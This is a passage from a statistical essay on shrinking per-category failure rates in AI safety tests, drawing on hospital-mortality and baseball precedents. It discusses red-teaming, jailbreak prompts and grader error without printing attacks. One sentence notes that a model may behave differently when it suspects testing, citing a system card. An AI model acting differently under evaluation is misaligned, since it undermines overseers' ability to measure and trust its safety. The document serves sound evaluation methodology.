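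This reply is convincing for differences that someone has anticipated, but it doesn't help with surprises, which are a large part of the reason for testing. Claude Opus 4.6 declined 88% of the answered prompts in that study but only 50% of those about indiscriminate weapons. No sensible grouping by policy would have put weapons together with specialized advice. The weapons figure covers at most ten answers and leaves out any prompts that the provider's filter blocked, so it may be partly due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also declined 50%, which makes chance variation in the answers less likely but doesn't rule out an unusual set of prompts.

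Finer categories don't guarantee similar rates either. Hate speech was the most consistently refused broad category in AIR-Bench 2024. Within it, the models mostly refused prompts about age, but many often complied with prompts about occupation or genetic information. *On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference* (2020) makes the general point that empirical Bayes assumes the cases are relevant to each other, which it calls questionable for most real problems. It proposes tailoring the prior to each case.

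The two approaches work best together. Sorting the categories by policy accounts for the expected differences, much as Ledoit and Wolf suggest separate values for stocks and bonds, and a heavy-tailed prior within each set allows for unexpected ones. But with only 14 categories, some sets would be too small to estimate how much their members differ.

### When the number of tests predicts the failure rate

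Giving each category its own weight can also mislead if the number of tests is related to the failure rate, which may happen when testers write more prompts for the categories they consider riskier.

*Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) studies this problem in the Opportunity Atlas, a set of estimates of how well children from poor families in each US neighborhood do as adults. One measure is the chance that a Black child from a poor family reaches the top fifth of incomes. Neighborhoods with few such children have noisy estimates, but they also tend to be richer and offer better chances, so ordinary shrinkage pulls their estimates toward a mean that is too low for them.

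This matters because people use the estimates to choose neighborhoods. A Seattle program encouraged families with housing vouchers to move to places with high shrunken estimates. On the program's measure, the link between noise and opportunity was weak enough that shrunken estimates still led to better choices than raw ones. On a few other measures the link was strong, and ordinary shrunken estimates led to worse choices, on average, than raw ones.

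Chen's method, called CLOSE, estimates how the mean and spread of the true values change with the standard error, then shrinks each estimate toward the mean for estimates of similar precision. In simulations based on 15 measures from the Atlas, CLOSE achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error. Ordinary shrinkage achieved 70% on average and only 40% on some measures.

In a safety test, the effect of shrinkage depends on whether the riskier categories have more or fewer tests. If they have more, shrinkage causes false alarms in safe categories, while the dangerous categories have enough tests to stay near their raw rates.

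The opposite case, in which the categories with few tests have high failure rates, is worse. It may arise if developers train their models hardest on the harms they test most. Suppose 20 categories have 100 tests each and a true failure rate of 5%, while another 20 have ten tests each and a true rate of 20%. The average over all tests is about 6.4%. If the estimates for the small categories put a weight of 0.66 on this mean, as they did for GPT-5.3, they will average 11%, little more than half the true rate.

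Chen considers ignoring a link between true values and precision more serious than leaving out other information, because an analyst who leaves out some known characteristic of the neighborhoods can still expect better estimates than the raw ones, while one who ignores this link may not. Pooled variances and the beta-binomial model deal with the link between a category's true rate and the noise in its raw rate, but not with how testers choose the number of prompts.

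The simplest protection is to give every category the same number of prompts, as SORRY-Bench does. Where that isn't possible, testers can plot the raw rates against the number of tests before shrinking them. CLOSE estimates a flexible curve from very many neighborhoods, but a few dozen safety categories would support a straight line at best. If the plot shows a clear slope, separate means for small and large categories would be safer than a single mean for all.

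## Whether the tests sample one stable rate

A good prior for the categories is not enough if the tests within a category don't all measure the same thing. Every formula so far treats a category's results as independent draws with one fixed chance of failure. Ledoit and Wolf made the corresponding assumption in finance, called stationarity, that past and future returns share one distribution.

Treating the tests in a safety category as samples of one stable rate assumes that they all run on one version of the model, the prompts come from one source, one grader marks every answer by the same standard, and no result depends on another. When these conditions hold, the usual formula for the sampling variance is valid and the shrinkage weight is correct. Real safety tests break all four conditions, and each violation affects shrinkage differently.

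### Changes to the model

A new version of a model can fulfill more or fewer harmful requests than the previous one. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that the average fulfillment rate rose from 12% for Llama-2 to 35% for Llama-3 (both 70-billion-parameter versions), but fell from 33% for Gemini-Pro to 7% for Gemini 1.5.

One update can also raise the failure rate in some categories and lower it in others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update to ChatGPT, compares six model versions on sets of difficult conversations. The table shows five versions in five of the eight categories, with scores converted to failure rates. A failure is an answer that OpenAI's policy disallows.

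| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5, May update | GPT-5.5, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 18.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% |
| Self-harm | 15.4% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Sexual content | 11.2% | 16.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Extremism | 5.7% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| Nonviolent crime | 6.6% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

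OpenAI found statistically significant changes between the last two columns only in gore and sexual content, and both got worse. The rise in extremism failures looks similar, but the scores are consistent with a test of only 53 conversations, so it amounts to two more failures.

None of this matters to an analyst who tests one version and shrinks its rates toward their own mean. It matters when the analyst adds results from an older version to get more tests per category. Suppose a category's failure rate has risen from 12% to 35%, as Llama's average did, and there are ten results from each version. The pooled rate will average 23.5%, 11.5 points too low for the new version. Its mean squared error is about the same as that of the ten new results alone, because the reduction in noise roughly offsets the bias. With 100 results from each version, there is less noise to remove, so pooling gives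 about six times the mean squared error of using the new results alone.

Shrinkage also makes real changes look smaller. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), the failure rate on gore rose by 16 points from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, while the average over all eight categories rose by 4. Shrinking each version's rates separately, with the weight of 0.62 from the earlier example of 12 categories, would have cut the 16-point rise to 9.

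OpenAI instead used a paired test, McNemar's, which suits this purpose better. Both versions answer the same conversations, and the test uses only those where one version passes and the other fails. Conversations that are hard or easy for both versions therefore add no noise to the comparison.

### Failures concentrated in a few prompts

Results within a category are often not independent, because some prompts fail almost every time and others almost never. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested five prompts from each of about 45 AIR-Bench categories, running each prompt three times on each of four models at temperature zero, the least random setting. On average, 14.4% of the answers failed, meaning they were harmful, complied with a request they should have refused, or made no sense. But for 81.7% of prompt-model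 pairs, none of the three answers failed.

If every answer had an independent 14.4% chance of failing, only 0.856³, or 63%, of the pairings would have had no failures. If each pairing either always failed or never did, the figure would have been 85.6%. The observed share is much closer to 85.6%. The pattern was especially strong for the worst model, which failed 31.9% of the time. It never failed on about two thirds of the prompts, whereas independence would predict 32%.

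A beta-binomial model fitted to the overall figures gives a correlation of about 0.8 between answers to the same prompt. This makes it possible to calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative about the category. It equals the number of answers divided by the standard correction for related tests, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is now the number of answers to each prompt. With five prompts and three answers to each, it is

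15 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) = 5.8.

So 15 answers are worth about six independent tests. In a later stage, Broadwater collected 100 answers to each prompt at temperature zero, or 500 per category. By the same formula, those 500 are still worth only about six independent tests. Part of the correlation comes from differences between models and between categories, so it is probably lower within a single category. But even if it were 0.6, the 500 answers would be worth only about eight.

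Repeated answers are useful for a different purpose, measuring how often a particular prompt fails. Broadwater found that models sometimes switched between refusing and complying with an identical prompt, even at temperature zero, and concluded that tests with few repetitions underestimate the risk. Such tests do undercount the prompts that can fail, since three answers will often miss an occasional failure. But they don't in general underestimate the failure rate, because the measured rate is right on average however few answers there are.

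Shrinkage helps with clustered prompts only if the analyst allows for the clustering. Otherwise the formula counts some noise as real differences between the categories and shrinks too little. In the example of 12 categories with 20 tests each, suppose each category's tests were ten prompts asked twice, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two results for each prompt. The sampling variance would be 1.6 times as large, at 0.0072 instead of 0.0045, and the James-Stein weight would rise from 0.62 to almost exactly 1. Every category would then get an estimate of about 10%, including the one with five failures. A prompt that fails every time is still worth fixing, whatever the estimate for its category.

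Different prompts can also be near-copies of each other. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) measured this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They used a statistic that is about 0.5 when texts are scattered at random and close to 1 when they form tight clusters. It was above 0.6 for all 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, scored between 0.61 and 0.66, and prompts from the security-testing tool Garak scored between 0.73 and 0.88.

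Their correction groups similar prompts, estimates one success rate for each group, and averages the groups with equal weight. It estimates the number of groups partly from the results. On four Garak attacks against two small models, the correction reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73%. Judging by the number of groups, the usual method seems to overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same range applied to a category with 20 prompts, they would provide about as much information as four to 15 independent ones.

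The correction can change how models compare. For one attack, the plain average success rate was 31% on the first model and 21% on the second. After the correction, the rates were 25% to 26% on the first and 24% on the second. When people sorted the prompts into groups by hand, the order reversed, with 20% on the first and 23% on the second.

Giving every group equal weight also changes what the rate measures, because fifty versions of one trick together count as much as a single unusual prompt. This is reasonable if the testers happened to write many versions, but not if real users try that trick more often. For the first model, the usual 95% interval ran from 22% to 40%, while the main corrected one ran only from 24% to 28%, even though the method had found fewer independent prompts. The corrected interval leaves out the luck of which kinds of prompt the testers included, because the statistical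 model treats the groups in the test as the only ones that matter. An analyst who wants to generalize to new prompts, as shrinkage does, has to add that noise.

### Grader error

Graders can disagree about the same answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The team then ran eight graders used in the field, ranging from a search for refusal phrases to GPT-4o with written criteria, on the same set of answers from Llama-2 and Llama-3. For one type of attack, the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. The paper's first author, serving as a human grader, found rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3.

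The cutoff for counting an answer as harmful also affected the success rate. One grader scored answers from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as harmful and 1.3% when only the top score did.

The errors were concentrated in certain types of harm. On Llama-3, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks the human marker identified, and 14 of those 16 involved misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 40 answers, including 34 that the human marker did not count as successful attacks. Nearly all of these 34 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool's overall rate of 7.7% is not far from the human marker's 5.0%, but only six answers count toward both rates.

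Suppose a grader catches a share *s* of the real failures in a category and wrongly marks a share *f* of the acceptable answers as failures. The raw rate will then average

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

instead of *p*. If *s* and *f* differ between categories, the analyst will see differences in failure rates that come from the grader.

Shrinkage reduces these false differences only because it reduces all differences. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% in every category, and the grader is perfect except on weapons, where it wrongly marks 20% of acceptable answers as failures. The raw rate for weapons will average 28%. With the prior from the earlier example (a mean of 10% that counts as much as 60 tests), 20 tests bring the estimate down to 14.5%. With 500 tests, the estimate is 26%, because the method gives more weight to a larger sample and doesn't correct for grader error. If the true failure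 rate for weapons were higher than for the other categories, shrinkage would hide part of that real difference.

Graders also change over time. GPT-5.5 Instant's failure rate on hate was 17% in OpenAI's May report and 0% in the August one, while its rate on gore rose from 30% to 40%. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable with the latest ones. This limits the use of earlier results as a prior, so an analyst who wants to borrow from an older model should rerun it on the current prompts with the current grader.

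### Prompts chosen because they work

Testers often choose prompts that they expect to cause failures. OpenAI built its difficult conversations around cases where its existing models were not yet responding well, and says that the error rates don't represent average use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Because these prompts are a sample of what worked on the earlier models, they favor any new model. As OpenAI points out, it is not surprising that the earlier models refuse fewer of them than GPT-6 Astra does.

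When testers search for failures, the failure rate partly depends on how they search. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, ran 22,500 automated attacks with the same attacking model and method, changing only the attacker's written instructions. The length of the instructions and how they described the harm both affected the success rate. The type of harm they named mattered almost as much as which model was attacked.

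Results from a search can also differ from what happens in use. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's policy, up from 3.3% for the previous model. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model with real users, and it is still investigating the difference. Results also depend on the setting. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better when given the safety instructions in the system prompt used on Anthropic's website.

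Shrinkage can correct one effect of adaptive testing, the inflation of raw failure rates when testers stop at the first failure. Suppose testers try up to 20 prompts in each category and stop at the first failure. If the true rate is 10%, the raw rates will average 25%, because a category that fails on the first prompt gets a raw rate of 100%. Total failures divided by total tests will still be close to 10% over many categories. The beta-binomial estimate also remains valid, because it depends only on how many tests failed and passed, not on why the testers stopped. It gives very little weight to a category's raw rate when that rate comes from a single test. However, the analyst needs to estimate the prior by maximum likelihood instead of matching the spread of the raw rates, which early stopping distorts.

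Shrinkage only works if every prompt in a category is equally likely to make the model fail. Red-teamers usually learn from each attempt and write a better prompt, so the chance of failure rises as they go. The category then has no single failure rate to estimate, and the result depends on how long and how skillfully they searched. Shrinkage doesn't correct for this. If testers searched harder in some categories than in others, it also mixes differences in effort with differences in the model's behavior.

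### A bias that all categories share

A larger sample doesn't help if it is chosen in a biased way. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* shows this with PRISM, a dataset in which people rated 68,371 answers from language models on a scale of 1 to 100 and chose the answers they preferred. Since every answer has a rating, the researchers could compare their estimates with the true averages in 63 groups. They drew samples in which rejected answers were about twice as likely to appear as chosen ones, then analyzed the samples as if they were random.

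People had given the chosen answers an average of 81.7 and the others 54.1, so the estimates were too low. As the samples grew, the bias persisted and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell well below 95%.

The published figures imply a bias of nearly 4 points. In the paper's random samples, the typical error was 2.5 points with a tenth of the answers and 1.7 points with a fifth. This bias would therefore reduce coverage to roughly 70% with the smaller sample and 40% with the larger one, which gives a narrower interval around the same wrong value. PRISM measures satisfaction, not harm, and the researchers chose the strength of the bias, but the same arithmetic applies to failure rates.

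Shrinkage has the same limitation, because it reduces random error but can't remove a bias that all the categories share. Suppose a strict grader or a difficult set of prompts raises every category's expected rate by the same amount, *c*. Write θᵢ for a category's true rate and θ̄ for the mean of the true rates. The raw rate averages θᵢ + *c*, and the common mean averages θ̄ + *c*. For a given weight, the shrunken estimate therefore averages

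*w*(θ̄ + *c*) + (1 − *w*)(θᵢ + *c*) = *w*θ̄ + (1 − *w*)θᵢ + *c*.

Shrinking the rates removes none of the shared bias, whatever the weight. Readers can't detect this bias from the results, because adding the same amount to every rate doesn't change their spread.

When tests share a bias, shrinkage can still make the estimates more accurate, but it can also make them look far more certain than they are. Suppose all 44 categories have a true rate of 10% and a shared bias raises the expected raw rate to 15%. With ten tests each, the typical error of a raw rate is about 12 points. Replacing every rate with the common mean reduces this to about 5 points, nearly all of it bias. But the standard error of that mean is only 1.7 points, so a 95% interval around it would contain the true rate only about one time in six. A single raw rate has a standard error of 11 points, so a raw rate of 15% would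 not be strong evidence against a true rate of 10%.

If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, this can bias the measured failure rates in every category in the same way. OpenAI lists such test awareness among the limits of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra.

Removing a shared bias requires information from outside the test. If the target comes from an unbiased source, such as a random sample of real conversations with careful human grading, the shrunken estimate keeps only (1 − *w*) of the bias. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* recommends using probability samples from the start, so that every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Developers can do this with a long list of benchmark prompts or a log of conversations. At present, conversations often reach human reviewers because of a complaint or an automatic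 flag. Attacks that nobody has tried yet can't be listed and sampled, so a failure rate for them will always depend on the prompts that testers think of.

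## Accuracy on average and accuracy in the worst category

If the tests are sound and the common mean is a reasonable target, shrinkage reduces the sum of squared errors over all the categories. Readers of a safety report may instead need accuracy in the worst category.

An investor has good reason to care about a sum. A portfolio's variance is a weighted sum of the entries in the covariance matrix, so errors in different entries partly cancel. With equal amounts in every stock, overstating one covariance by 0.01 and understating another by 0.01 leaves the estimate of the portfolio's variance unchanged. (An optimizer spoils some of this by favoring the entries that are too low.)

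Some questions depend on the failure rates in all categories together. To estimate how many harmful answers a model gives per day, a developer would multiply each category's failure rate by the number of requests in that category and add up the results. But most decisions concern one category at a time, such as whether to retrain the model on requests about weapons or block them. If the estimate for weapons is 15 points too low, better estimates for defamation and legal advice don't help with that decision.

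Researchers still tend to judge shrinkage by its average error. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimated language models' accuracy on many topics at once, and their shrunken estimates had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the raw ones. That average doesn't show how large the error was for the most unusual topic.

### When shrinkage makes one estimate worse

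Take one category with sampling variance σ² whose true rate lies a distance *d* from the target. The raw rate has a mean squared error of σ². With a fixed shrinkage weight *w*, the shrunken estimate has a mean squared error of

(1 − *w*)²σ² + *w*²*d*².

Shrinkage makes this category's estimate worse if the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when

*d*² > σ²(2 − *w*) / *w*.

With a weight of 0.25, shrinkage does harm only when the category is more than 2.6 standard errors from the target. This threshold falls to 1.7 standard errors with a weight of 0.5 and to 1.3 with a weight of 0.75. The weight is larger when the other categories are more alike, so shrinkage can then harm a category that is closer to the target.

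If the true rates follow a normal distribution and the weight is correct, few categories are that far from the mean. At a weight of 0.5, shrinkage worsens the estimates for about 8% of categories, and the share never exceeds 16% at any weight. But these categories have the highest and lowest true rates, and people run safety tests largely to find the highest.

In Efron and Morris's worst case, shrinking *K* means makes the expected squared error for one of them about *K*/4 times that of its raw estimate. This happens when all the other means equal the target and that one is about √*K* standard errors away. The weight that minimizes total expected squared error is then about one half, which moves the outlying estimate halfway to the target and gives it a squared bias of about *K*σ²/4, where σ is the standard error. With 44 categories, the expected squared error is about 11 times that of the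 raw rate.

### One dangerous category among twenty

A less extreme example has 20 categories with ten tests each. The true failure rate is 5% in 19 categories and 40% in the other. The mean is 6.75%, the average sampling variance is 0.0057 and the between-category variance is 0.0061. The weight on the mean is therefore 0.0057 / (0.0057 + 0.0061) = 0.48. The table treats the mean and the weight as known. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

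| | Raw rates | Shrunken estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate, ordinary category (true rate 5%) | 5% | 5.8% |
| Average estimate, dangerous category (true rate 40%) | 40% | 24% |
| Typical error, ordinary category | 6.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Typical error, dangerous category | 15.5 points | 17.9 points |
| Sum of squared errors, all 20 | 0.114 | 0.058 |

Shrinkage halves the total error, which is an improvement by almost any summary measure of accuracy. But the estimated failure rate for the one category that needs attention averages 24% instead of 40%.

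Shrinking raises the typical error for that category only from 15.5 to 17.9 points, but the shrunken estimate is usually too low, whereas the raw rate is too high about as often as it is too low.

In practice the analyst also has to estimate the weight on the common mean, which makes shrinkage strongest when the dangerous category's raw failure rate is already too low by chance. About one time in eight, that category will show exactly two failures. The raw rates then look less spread out, and if the other 19 categories behave as expected, the James-Stein weight rises to about 0.86 and the estimate for the dangerous category is 8%. With six failures, the weight would be only 0.33 and the estimate 43%.

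The dangerous category also reduces the benefit of shrinkage for the others, as *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes about exceptional cases in general. The other 19 categories have identical true rates, so without the dangerous one the analyst could replace their raw rates with a single mean that has a standard error of 1.6 points. With the dangerous category included, their typical error is 3.7 points.

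### The category with the highest raw rate

The raw rates can also be biased. Each is right on average only if the reader picked the category before seeing the results. The highest rate in a table tends to be too high, as the example of 44 identical categories showed.

In that example, the highest raw rate averages about 35%, although every true rate is 10%. Shrinkage would remove nearly all of that exaggeration. The same effect appears in the baseball data, where the players do differ in ability. The four best hitters in the first 45 attempts averaged .367 in those attempts and .286 over the rest of the season. Their shrunken estimates averaged .284.

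If the true rates come from the analyst's prior, the average true rate among all categories with a given raw rate equals the shrunken estimate. The reader's reason for looking at a particular category doesn't matter, because the estimate already allows for the luck that put it at the top.

The guarantee covers groups of similar-looking categories and depends on the prior. Clemente was one of those four hitters, and his estimate was much too low. In the example of 20 categories, the dangerous category has the highest raw rate, with no ties, about 81% of the time. When it does, its raw rate averages 45%, which is 5 points too high, and its shrunken estimate averages 26%, which is 14 points too low, so shrinking introduces a larger error than the one it corrects.

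The analyst can't tell from the table which of the two situations applies, but can find out by testing the highest category again with new prompts. With 30 new prompts, a true rate of 40% would produce about 12 failures and a true rate of 5% only one or two. The new results also remove the exaggeration, because the analyst didn't use them to choose the category, and they require no assumption about the other categories. Shrinkage is a reasonable substitute only when a second test isn't possible.

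### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris knew that their method could badly misjudge an exceptional case, and proposed a compromise called limited translation. The analyst shrinks each estimate as usual but moves it no more than a set distance from its raw value.

For the baseball players, they set the limit at 0.68 standard errors. This cut the largest possible expected squared error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average, and kept 80% of the savings in total error. Clemente's estimate rose from .290 to .351, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season.

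The limit made the estimate for another player, Thurman Munson, worse. He hit only .178 in his first 45 attempts, mostly through bad luck, and went on to hit .316. Ordinary shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, but the limit held it at .218. Munson's error was the largest in the table under every version of the method, so in this dataset the limit increased the worst error even though it reduces the worst expected error. The total squared error was 5.8 with this limit, 4.5 with a slightly looser one and 5.0 with none, compared with 17.6 for the raw averages. One set of 18 players is too little data to show which limit is best, but all three versions keep most of the improvement over the raw averages.

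The same limit works well in the example of 20 categories. At the overall failure rate, a raw rate has a standard error of 7.9 points, so the limit would keep each estimate within 5.4 points of its raw rate. The estimate for the dangerous category would average 35% instead of 24%. The sum of squared errors would still fall by about 49%, compared with just under 50% without the limit, because most ordinary categories have zero or one failure and their estimates move by less than the limit allows.

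The estimator in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* moves no estimate by more than a fixed amount. It sets differences from a common value to zero if they are smaller than that amount, and reduces larger differences by that amount.

Safety testers worry more about underestimates than overestimates, so another option is to limit only the downward moves and let categories with low raw rates rise toward the mean as usual. The estimates would then average slightly more than the overall failure rate.

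### Counting some errors as worse than others

The sum of squared errors gives a 10-point error on weapons the same weight as a 10-point error on legal advice. An obvious fix is to multiply each category's squared error by a number that reflects how harmful its failures are.

Weighting each category's squared error by its harm does not change the estimates if each category has its own estimate under a given prior, because the value that minimizes the expected squared error also minimizes ten times that error. Harm weights matter only when the analyst uses one shrinkage weight for all the categories, and even then only if the more harmful categories differ from the others in their noise or their distance from the mean.

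In the example, multiplying the dangerous category's error by ten would lower the best shared weight from about one half to 0.23 and raise the average estimate for that category to 32%. But this calculation uses the true rates. Before the test, an analyst may know that weapons are more harmful than legal advice, but not that the model's failure rate on weapons is far above the mean. Past results would suggest the opposite, since models have refused most requests about violent crime and far fewer requests for advice.

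A second fix is to penalize underestimates more than overestimates. Suppose the penalty per point is *c* times as large for underestimates. The best estimate is then the value that the true rate has a *c* / (*c* + 1) probability of falling below, instead of the mean of the distribution that combines the prior with the data. If *c* is 9, the estimate is the 90th percentile of that distribution.

*Efficient Empirical Bayes prediction under check loss using Asymptotic Risk Estimates* (2015) develops shrinkage methods for this kind of loss, called check loss. The methods set the target and the amount of shrinkage by estimating the loss that would result, rather than by the usual approach of fitting the prior to the spread of the data.

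Suppose a beta prior has a mean of 6.75%, and that mean gets a weight of 0.48 when a category has ten tests. A category with four failures in ten then has a shrunken estimate of 24% and a 90th percentile of about 37%. For a category with no failures, the estimate is 3% and the 90th percentile is about 8%. Using the 90th percentile raises the figure more for a category with little data than for a well-tested one, because its true rate is more uncertain. That is sensible for a warning system, where a lack of evidence shouldn't count as evidence of safety. Presenting these figures as best estimates would be misleading, since nearly all of them are deliberately too high. A prior that makes high rates too improbable will still produce a 90th percentile that is too low.

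### Order and spread

Many readers of a table of failure rates by category want to know which categories are worst and how much the categories differ. Neither raw rates nor shrunken estimates are designed to show this.

Raw rates vary more between categories than the true rates do, and shrunken estimates vary less than the true rates. With the ideal weight, the shrunken estimates have a variance of (1 − *w*)τ², where τ² is the between-category variance. In the earlier example of 12 categories, the raw rates have a standard deviation of 7.7 points, the true rates an estimated 3.8, and the estimates from the Ledoit-Wolf weight 1.8. A reader of the shrunken table would conclude that the model behaves more uniformly across categories than it does.

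In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, a committee of statisticians reviewed how the US government measures hospitals' death rates (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012). The committee suggests adding a second set of estimates whose overall distribution has the right center, spread and shape. In AI safety tests, this second set could be used to estimate how many categories have failure rates above 20%, but it would be less accurate for each category than ordinary shrunken estimates.

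When every category has the same number of tests, shrinkage doesn't change how the categories rank by failure rate. Because of the noise in the 12-category example, both the raw and the shrunken rates put two randomly chosen categories in the right order only about two-thirds of the time.

When some categories have fewer tests than others, those with few tests rank at the top or bottom too often by raw rates and too rarely by shrunken rates, as counties do on Gelman and Price's maps. Ranking by statistical significance also puts them at the extremes too rarely. In *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public*, Silber (2019) describes a 1980s study that ranked hospitals this way, and notes that small hospitals will always look average because they have too few patients for any difference to be significant. In a safety test with an expected failure rate of 10%, three failures in ten tests would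 not be significant at the usual 5% level, but 16 in 100 would be.

The best way to rank categories depends on how the reader will use the ranking. Suppose the prior has a mean of 10% and counts as much as ten tests. A category with two failures in ten tests then has a shrunken estimate of 15%, and one with 15 failures in 100 has an estimate of 14.5%. But the chance that the true failure rate exceeds 30% is nearly 5% for the first category and less than one in 10,000 for the second. A tester looking for categories with very high failure rates should therefore examine the first one next, though a developer who wants to remove the most failures might have no preference.

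Rankings based on shrunken figures can also be unstable. Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people, publishes shrunken death rates for hospitals. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* compared the figures for 2014–2017 with those for 2015–2018. Although the periods overlapped, 73% of the 2,231 hospitals with a heart-attack death rate moved to a different tenth of the ranking, and 45% moved to a different quarter.

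### Medicare's hospital death rates

A long dispute over hospital death rates is the closest precedent for shrinking safety results. In 2007, Medicare launched a model that estimates the share of each hospital's heart-attack patients who die within 30 days. It adjusts for how ill the patients were and shrinks each hospital's result toward the national rate. Patients can look up the estimates on a public website, Hospital Compare.

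Many hospitals treat only a few heart attacks a year. Silber calculated that for the smallest fifth of hospitals, the hospital's own results get about 5% of the weight and the national rate gets 95%. Even at very large hospitals, the hospital's own results generally get less than half the weight. The website doesn't show the raw rates, so readers can't see how far an estimate has moved.

Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) objected that this hides poor results at small hospitals. Earlier research had found that hospitals that treat a condition less often tend to have worse results. Silber's team compared the model's figures with actual deaths, using Medicare records of 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated death rates at hospitals with few heart-attack patients, and adding the number of patients to the model improved its predictions. In a later article,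 Silber put the risk of death 50% higher at the smallest fifth of hospitals, taken as a group, than at the largest fifth.

Ash and colleagues defend shrinkage itself. In their example, a hospital treats two heart-attack patients, so its raw death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Publishing that figure would be a mistake, because the national rate is about 16% and any hospital's true rate is very likely between 5% and 25%. They also argue that it is appropriate to shrink the reported differences a lot if the true differences are small.

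But they conceded much of the criticism. They cited unpublished work by Wolfe and Kalbfleisch, which compared shrinkage with estimating each hospital separately. Shrinkage had lower error on average but higher error for exceptional hospitals, and it was considerably worse at detecting them. The committee made it a top priority to examine shrinkage targets that depend on a hospital's characteristics.

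The committee was more cautious about using the number of patients for this. Some small hospitals are good, and it would be unfair to pull their estimates toward the higher average death rate of small hospitals. A hospital may also have few patients because its past results were poor, which would make the number partly a consequence of quality. And small hospitals' patients may be sicker in ways the records don't capture.

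George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, then tested the competing models on new patients. Silber and Rosenbaum were also on this team, so the team was not neutral. Their data covered 377,615 heart-attack cases at 4,289 hospitals. They fitted the models to two years of records and made predictions for the following six months.

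No one can check a prediction for a single hospital with three patients, but researchers can check the predictions for hundreds of small hospitals together. The 747 hospitals with the fewest patients treated 1,302 people during those six months. The team matched each of these people with five similar patients at the hospitals with the most patients. The table compares the deaths in both groups with the predictions of Medicare's model and of a model whose target depends on the number of patients.

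| | Smallest fifth of hospitals | Largest fifth, similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Observed death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Model with a target based on patient numbers | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The real gap was 8.5 points, but Medicare's model predicted 1.5. The model estimated that small hospitals were close to average. George and colleagues asked, "Is this a discovery or an assumption?" and concluded that it was a mistake. They add that Stein's result has encouraged people to believe that shrinkage can do no harm, but that an estimate shrunk strongly toward the wrong target is poor.

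Even after matching, the patients at small hospitals may have been sicker in some unrecorded way. That would matter for explaining the deaths, but both models used the same records, and only one predicted the death rates well.

Medicare's model classified 30 of 4,396 hospitals as having high death rates, none in the quarter with the fewest patients. The team's most detailed model, which also used staffing levels and the ability to perform certain heart procedures, classified 1,028 as high, including 906 of the 1,116 smallest.

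A hospital with a handful of patients gets its label mainly because of results at similar hospitals. George and colleagues acknowledge that a good small hospital may be unable to overcome its peers' poor results. Silber replies that the estimates are still less biased on average, and that Medicare's method makes small hospitals look average however good or bad they are. According to Silber, Medicare had not appreciably changed the model by 2019.

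A safety tester can use George and colleagues' check. In the earlier example, 20 categories had only ten tests each and a true failure rate of 20%, but their shrunken estimates averaged 11%. Together, those categories have 200 tests, enough to estimate their joint failure rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The tester could therefore easily detect the 9-point gap, which would show that these categories need their own shrinkage target.

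The check works only for groups that the tester thinks to examine. Critics of Medicare's model knew from earlier research to look at small hospitals, and they found that its estimates for hundreds of them were wrong in the same direction. A single dangerous category has no group of similar categories to examine with it. If it has only ten tests, the table cannot show whether shrinkage has corrected for bad luck or hidden a real problem.

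## Better targets than the common mean, and how they performed

Medicare's model predicted poorly at small hospitals because it pulled their death rates toward a national average that didn't describe them. George and colleagues got better predictions from the same sparse records by changing the target. A safety tester who can't run more prompts can also change the target, basing it on known features of the categories, a taxonomy that groups related harms, or other models' results in the same categories. Researchers have tried all three on AI systems, though most of their experiments measured accuracy, not safety.

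### A regression on category features

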